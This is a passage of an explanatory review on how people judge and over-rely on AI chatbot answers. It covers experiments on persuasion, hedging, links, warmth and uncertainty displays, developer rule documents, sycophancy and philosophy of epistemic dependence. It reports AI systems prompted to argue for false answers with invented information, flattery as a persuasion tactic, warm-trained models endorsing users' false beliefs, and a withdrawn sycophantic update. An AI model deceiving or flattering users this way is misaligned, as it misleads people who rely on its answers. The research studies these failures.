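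*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination in 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which participants could not see.

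The models' hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore left out most of the useful information in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The experiments may exaggerate this overconfidence, because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time would have been badly overconfident here but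 not necessarily in daily life. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain the low discrimination scores, because participants could still have rated right answers higher than wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in answers with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when the model gave no reasons. They seem to have treated length as a sign of quality, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

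Wording that reflected the model's real confidence improved calibration and discrimination, but it did not make participants' answers to the exam questions more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look for another source.

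The three models are long out of date, and newer ones may express doubt differently. There is less reason to think readers have become better at spotting errors in subjects they don't know.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

People who get many answers from the same chatbot might learn how far to trust it, even if they can't tell whether an individual answer is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the questions were counterintuitive, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In a trial run, students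 got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer in two of those four. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. Some participants found out the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

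| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were very unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were very unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, some in other groups) | One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
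| 3 | One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The rates were 38% for the good adviser and 48% for the bad one, but that gap could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

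Everyone counted in the 67% figure gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In experiment 3, the fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the other answer. Participants had seen the adviser be right on all four earlier questions, including two that they had confidently answered wrong. They had good reason to trust it, and that trust made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. Feedback had taught them how reliable the adviser was, but not how to judge whether a particular answer was right.

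Experiment 1 shows that learning could be weak even with feedback. An adviser that is always wrong about two-choice questions is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer. Yet after four failures in a row, the unhelpful adviser changed 61% of people's minds. About 40% would have switched by chance, since they were close to guessing on these questions. The same participants rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many followed advice from a source they said they distrusted.

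People mostly trusted the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build as it proved itself. In experiment 1, the share of people who switched when the adviser disagreed with them rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth if the adviser was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% if the adviser was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was never right. In experiment 2, without feedback, the share showed no clear trend in any group. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they learn of errors. A good record may still increase trust a little. In experiment 4, one comparison of similar questions suggests that it raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, but another found no significant rise.

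In the conversations without feedback in experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a right answer, and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. These figures cover only the first four conversations. People who had resisted its false arguments were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. They seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

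Whether the AI was right mattered much more when people were confident in their original answer. Combining all four experiments, the researchers estimate that when someone was 50% confident, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right. But only 21% of participants' original answers had a confidence of 90% or more, and 45% of those were wrong. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not help people resist persuasion, but those who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

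### Do people follow AI more than other people?

The fourth experiment had 386 adult participants, recruited online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. In first conversations where the two sides disagreed, before either adviser had a track record, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

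This doesn't show that people prefer AI to human experts, because the human advisers were strangers who knew no more about the questions than the people they advised. About half the time, they had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. GPT-5 was better than an unprepared stranger at arguing a case, and its fluency could account for much of the gap.

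To see what made conversations persuasive, the researchers used a model to label 3,563 of them for 14 features, such as appeals to authority and use of mathematics. Flattery was the only opening tactic by the AI advisers that predicted success. When the adviser opened with it, the odds that the person came to agree were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree.

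The experiments have other limits. The first three used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for being right. Most importantly, ordinary chatbots do not usually have instructions to defend a false answer, and one that is wrong by accident may argue less skilfully or give way when challenged. The results are probably close to a worst case for questions that people find confusing but don't care much about.

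### "Cognitive surrender"

Jones and colleagues' participants had to answer every question before hearing any advice, which few people do before opening a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to ask for advice. Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

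In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People who had access to ChatGPT consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

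| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No access to AI | 45.8% |
| Access to AI, which gave right answers | 71.0% |
| Access to AI, which gave wrong answers | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term goes beyond what they measured, because a person who adopts a wrong answer may have checked it and found the explanation convincing. The AI's wrong answers were also the ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants who appeared to follow it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%.

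These figures also show that a very unreliable AI still helped people on average. If half its answers are wrong, people with access to it get about 51% of the questions right, five points more than people without it. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, they would break even with one that was right only about 36% of the time. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on most kinds of factual question, so someone with access to one would gain much more.

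People misjudged how well they had done. Access to the AI raised their confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a similar result from experiments by Fernandes and colleagues with questions like those on the American law school admission test. People who used a language model scored about 3 points higher than a baseline group, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

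In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI more consulted it more and were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. This fits the idea that trust affects reliance, but the researchers measured trust only after the questions, so using the AI could also have affected people's trust ratings.

In the second experiment, a time limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy with or without AI. In the third, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payments or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

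Knowing the AI's record could not have produced this improvement by itself, because the errors came at random and people couldn't predict the next one from past mistakes. People must have checked more of the answers, which they could do with a little arithmetic. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so it's unclear which helped more. Even in this group, people who consulted the AI adopted more than half of its wrong answers.

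Records of what people do on screen show more directly how carefully they check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in the answers GPT-4 gave to 77 people, who used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who accepted more of the errors were more likely to skip reading the task closely and to copy and paste whole sections of the answers. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question about the doubtful point, but then accepted the error anyway. Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check because its second answer may repeat the mistake.

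### Rejecting good advice

Researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that it can do as much harm. Some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is much more accurate than they are, and explanations don't always change this.

One cause is that people overestimate their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages, with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice significantly less and missed correct answers as a result. People who do badly at a task often overrate themselves, so those who would gain most from advice may be the least willing to take it.

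The researchers tried to correct this with a tutorial that showed people which questions they had got wrong and why. People's views of themselves became more accurate, but their use of the AI's advice improved only a little, by an amount that could be due to chance. Among people who had underestimated themselves, the tutorial raised their opinion of their own ability but made their use of the advice worse. The researchers suggest that these people came to feel superior to the AI. Reliance depends on how people think they compare with the system, so a more accurate view of oneself can lead to worse decisions if one's view of the AI is still wrong.

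*To Err Is AI!* (2024) also supports this explanation. Participants underestimated the AI's performance, which could make them reject good advice even if they judged their own ability correctly. The researchers also warn against showing people the system's weaknesses first, because a bad first impression can put them off advice that is mostly sound.

Dietvorst and colleagues found, according to He and colleagues, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues instead found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. They also found that experts may discount an algorithm's advice more than laypeople do.

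The two effects are compatible if people begin by favouring the algorithm and then judge its mistakes harshly. Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment fits this account quite well. By the last conversation, people followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors reduced people's reliance on the AI far more than their reliance on human advisers, but they still followed the unreliable AI at least as often as the human advisers.

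### Trivia players and their AI teammates

People can use AI advice very well under the right conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best system answered about 80% of the questions correctly and the worst about 30%, but players did not know at first which were which.

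In one part of each game, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer without asking anyone. A wrong answer could lose points and barred the whole team from that question. Teams could mute an AI they didn't trust. One AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates muted it at once. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. But teams usually muted too late, after the AI had lost them points, and sometimes far too early.

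In the other part, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and failed to switch from a wrong answer to a right one only 3.9% of the time.

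The second error became much more common when one of the two AIs agreed with the players' wrong answer. In those cases, teams missed the right answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence scores helped little, since when their answers conflicted, the more confident AI was right only about half the time. Still, the teams got better with practice, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament.

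### Why the results differ

The trivia players had advantages that most participants in the other studies lacked. They were experts who cared about winning, discussed each decision together and could compare two AIs. They also saw during play which AIs answered correctly. Their AIs' mistakes were genuine, whereas GPT-4.5 was instructed to make its wrong answers as convincing as possible.

Part of the gap between 1.7% and 79.8% also comes from how the researchers counted errors. Gor and colleagues counted over-reliance only when a team gave up a right answer it already had, while Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer people adopted, even if they would have been wrong anyway.

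The rest depends largely on how hard the question is for the person answering. Trivia players who know a fact usually know that they know it, so their confidence is a good reason to ignore an AI that disagrees. On Jones and colleagues' counterintuitive questions, people's strongest convictions were wrong almost half the time, so being sure was a poor reason to resist a fluent argument. On Steyvers and colleagues' exam questions, most people knew too little to do better than the model. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, which lies in between, people often answer wrongly at first, but many can find the mistake if they have a reason to look.

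People's confidence in their own answers therefore helps only when it reflects real knowledge. It protected the trivia players from bad advice, but it kept participants in He and colleagues' study from taking good advice. Confidence doesn't always block good and bad advice equally. In Jones and colleagues' combined data, the AI persuaded about 60% of people to abandon a right answer they had held with 90% confidence, and about 77% to abandon a wrong answer they had held with the same confidence.

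People who can't judge an answer themselves can still learn from feedback how often its source is right. But the experiments made this easy, because participants found out the truth within minutes and the advisers ranged from always right to always wrong. Popular chatbots differ much less in accuracy. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 85% of the time, and a user checks 20 answers from the weaker one. The user should expect three mistakes, but there is about an 18% chance that they will see one or none and take it for the better system. Few users ever check 20 answers on the same kind of question, and the company might well replace the model before they finish.

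## What makes people trust an answer more or less, and can design correct misplaced trust?

Few people test a chatbot on enough questions to learn how reliable it is, so researchers have tried to help them judge each answer by adding a hedge, a link or an explanation, or by changing its tone. Most of these changes affect how often people accept an answer, but few clearly improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

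### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer, and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. In a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in a third, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

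When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges got 33.0% of the questions right, compared with 47.8% for those who saw first-person hedges and 40.1% for those who saw impersonal ones. When the AI was right, all three groups scored about 89–90%, so the hedges barely reduced accuracy.

A fourth group, which had no AI, scored 64.7% on the questions the AI got wrong, far better than any group that saw its answers, and 77.9% on the questions it got right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, unhedged answers would help them only when more than about 75% were right. With first-person hedges, that threshold would fall to about 58%.

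The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. The first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This group also did better than the no-hedge group on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%), perhaps because seeing a few hedges had made them more cautious.

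Impersonal hedges may be weaker because readers blame the question instead of the system. About 21% of readers shown first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those shown impersonal ones. Only the first-person hedges clearly raised overall accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings could still be due to chance.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time with "I'm pretty confident it's". If a model uses the last two phrases interchangeably, people will still react to them very differently.

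Numbers avoid that ambiguity, but they have not worked better so far. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. Others saw either a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning or red shading on the words with higher uncertainty. None of these displays improved accuracy, which was 62–65% with them and 66% without.

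The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram cut the rate at which people opened a link from 56% to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside sources. If so, their assessments were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores. The scores may be at fault, because models are often confident when wrong, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good scores. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, wording that matched the model's real confidence did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

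### Explanations, links and contradictions

In a later experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues varied whether an AI's answer came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions drawn from children's books of strange facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. On each question, fewer than half the people in a trial run had chosen the right answer. The AI's answers were wrong half the time, and the researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves.

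An explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. Links worked better, raising acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and lowering acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2%. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of that drop, bringing acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9%.

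Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link still got only 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Participants said links made an answer more credible, and one person in the earlier medical experiment assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Biswas and Lin cite experimental evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the claim only weakly. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the benefit would probably be smaller with links like those in Google's AI Overviews, which did not fully support more than half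 of the correct answers in Oumi's February test.

People also noticed some contradictions. Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how many right answers people would reject because of one.

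A contradiction can prompt someone to keep asking questions. In interviews before the main experiment, one participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to both 2008 and 2006. The participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

### Warm answers and clarifying questions

*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language, but gave the same information. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot.

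The researchers treat this as a sign that warmth increases over-reliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer also nearly doubled, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to make people more likely to agree with answers in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Training a chatbot to be warmer may also make its answers less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to respond more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warm versions had error rates about 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Making a chatbot friendlier could therefore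 lead it to make more errors and users to accept more of them, though a different training method might avoid the added errors.

People may also check less when a chatbot seems to have understood them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to judge an assistant's plans for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Some plans broke a stated requirement, such as one that recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

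Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more good plans unchanged (76% against 61%) but also more faulty ones (52% against 39%). They had some reason to accept more, because their plans followed the preferences they had given, while the others got a random choice. But that can't explain why participants accepted 60% of faulty plans when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. They seem to have assumed that a topic they had already discussed needed less checking.

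### Telling people about a system's limits

Developers could also describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who assessed 15 predictions by a skin cancer image classifier. Some participants saw no examples beforehand, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A final group saw both and also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result.

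The warning did not lower people's trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw it rated their trust in individual predictions at about 73, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. Being open about a weakness may have made the system seem more honest, or the extra information may have made it feel familiar. Trust in the warned group did not clearly differ from trust in the groups that saw only examples.

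People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, either, but they had little to learn from because they didn't find out which predictions were right. The researchers measured ratings, not decisions, so nobody knows whether the warning would have led people to reject more false diagnoses. Doctors and patients also use a skin classifier differently from a chatbot, which answers questions on every subject, with weaknesses that vary by subject.

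### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt people before they adopt an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such measures, known as "cognitive forcing". Participants had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

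Later experiments suggest that deciding first helps mainly when people know something about the subject. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study committed to an answer before every conversation, but many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. The trivia experts in Gor and colleagues' study also answered first, and they used the AI's advice very well. Someone with no idea which of two drugs is dangerous gains little from having to guess before reading the AI's reply.

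Prompting people to challenge the AI afterwards has also had little effect. In the interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues gave 16 people ready-made prompts that asked ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong or told it to try again. People kept their original answer in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. The sample is small, but it suggests that questioning the same system again can make people feel they have checked an answer without helping them check it.

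Zheng and colleagues cite a more hopeful finding that questions designed to make users reason about an answer can help them notice flawed claims. The questions in their own experiment asked about people's preferences before the answer and did not prompt them to examine it.

### What people question in real conversations

Outside experiments, people choose their own questions and decide for themselves whether to doubt the reply. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to those who carried on was about 10% higher. A statistical model using only the features of an answer predicted the user's reaction barely better than chance (AUC 0.55).

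Users' scepticism depended more on the conversation. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of those answers, compared with 28.7% overall. These sceptical conversations were most common when people wanted technical help or information, and least common when they wanted help with writing.

*The Decision to Verify* found similar results in an experiment that used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. Participants were not detectably more or less likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, which would leave the most trusting users least protected from false answers.

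Checking didn't reliably help, either. People who visited more websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources disagree. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the answer on many websites is elephants. People who knew more about AI and chatbots were better at rejecting wrong answers, and were not clearly worse at accepting right ones. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found.

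Real conversations can't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong, because a user who disputes a correct date counts as sceptical, just like one who catches a mistake. The records also leave out what people believed and what they looked up elsewhere. Hedges may seem to prompt questions only because chatbots hedge more on difficult topics, where people would have questioned the answers anyway. Many of these users also chose to share their conversations publicly, and they may differ from people who keep theirs private.

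### How developers tell models to behave

Developers can also try to change a model's habits through written rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. The comparison here uses the constitution published in January 2026 and the Model Spec as it stood in 2025.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty** | Claude should admit when it doesn't know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has | The model should express uncertainty when that would, or should, affect what the user does |
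| **Disagreement** | Claude should give its real assessment, even when the user will not like it | The facts in an answer should not change to suit the user's opinion |
| **Independent judgement** | Claude should encourage independent thinking and avoid reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection | The model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and should help them make their own decisions |

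Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the Model Spec agree on most of this. Anthropic describes the right manner as "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The documents differ most clearly on reliance. Anthropic accepts that someone may want a piece of code without learning to write it, but asks Claude to consider whether the person would be happy with that dependence if they thought about it. The Model Spec puts more weight on not pushing users towards particular conclusions.

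OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment supports ranking no answer above a hedged wrong one. People adopted about 48% of the AI's wrong answers even when it hedged in the first person, while people without AI got most of the same questions right.

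Some results described earlier roughly test these rules, although they come from tests designed for other purposes. Claude Fable 5.2 had a hallucination rate of about 57% on AA-Omniscience, so it often does not admit when it doesn't know. The chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' test often failed to correct a false detail in a question. The rules describe what developers are aiming for, and users can't assume that a given answer follows them.

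### The reward for agreeing

One reason models fall short is that developers train them partly on people's approval. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the people comparing answers can't tell which one is true, the chatbot learns to produce whatever else they like, such as confidence or agreement. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

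Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined data from such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one that did not.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check.

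The design experiments show the same conflict between what people prefer and what helps them. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges got more questions right but were the least willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, but they accepted more of its mistakes. A company that chose designs by user preference would therefore drop the hedges and keep the questions.

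User ratings are a better guide to accuracy when users can find out whether an answer worked. Someone given a line of code that doesn't run soon discovers this and rates it badly, but a person who asks whether two drugs are safe together will usually rate the answer without learning whether it was correct. Developers can reduce the problem by training models on questions with known answers, but this is harder for matters of judgement.

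### Which measures help people tell right from wrong?

The table shows how each measure changed the gap between the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they accepted. A positive number in the last column means people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in gap (points) |
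|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges on half the answers | *I’m Not Sure, But…* | 88.5% → 90.2% | 67.0% → 52.2% | +16.5 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | *I’m Not Sure, But…* | 88.5% → 88.7% | 67.0% → 59.9% | +7.3 |
| Links | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67.2% → 73.4% | 78.2% → 68.2% | +16.2 |
| Explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | +6.4 |
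| Shading on uncertain words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 82.7% → 88.6% | 51.7% → 57.3% | +0.3 |
| Uncertainty score for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | 82.7% → 82.0% | 51.7% → 51.9% | −0.9 |
| One uncertainty score for the answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 82.7% → 76.6% | 51.7% → 55.1% | −9.5 |
| Questions about preferences beforehand | Zheng and colleagues | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% | +2 |

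First-person hedges and working links did best at correcting misplaced trust, and both gave people a reason or a way to consult something other than the AI. The smaller changes, including the 9.5-point fall, could be due to chance. Shading, preference questions and warmth mostly made people accept more answers, both right and wrong.

By contrast, people in *The Decision to Verify* who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Distrusting every answer looks more useful in these experiments than it would be in daily life, because at least half the AI answers in them were wrong. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance of all answers by 10 percentage points. If the system is right half the time, people reject five more wrong answers and five more right ones out of every 100. If it is right 90% of the time, they reject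 one more wrong answer and nine more right ones.

The same problem affects hedges. Within Kim and colleagues' first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Let q be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, hedging helps only when

8.4q > 3.7(1 − q),

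which means that q has to be above about 31%. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 43%. A system that is right 90% of the time and hedges at random would therefore leave its users worse off on the answers it hedges. If it hedged mainly on the answers it was likely to get wrong, it could do better than the systems in these experiments, because the hedge itself would tell people which answers to check.

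## When is it reasonable to defer to a system that knows more than you do?

People had to rely on sources they couldn't check long before chatbots existed, and philosophers have mostly studied the problem using the examples of doctors, scientists and witnesses. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

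Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. A patient may know nothing about heart rhythms but know that the cardiologist has studied them systematically for a long time. If relying on experts in this way weren't rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig considers absurd.

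Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, whose teams searched more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they wanted. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson may raise an objection, but has to let the expert decide whether it is a good one. The main exception is when the layperson has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

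Hardwig argues that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot gives a fact that could be looked up, the chain probably ends with whoever wrote the training text, though the user usually can't trace it. When GPT-6 Astra corrected the physicists' own solutions, no person had the right answer beforehand, so the chain ended in the model's calculation. The physicists could check that calculation, but most users could not.

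### Should an expert's answer replace your own reasons?

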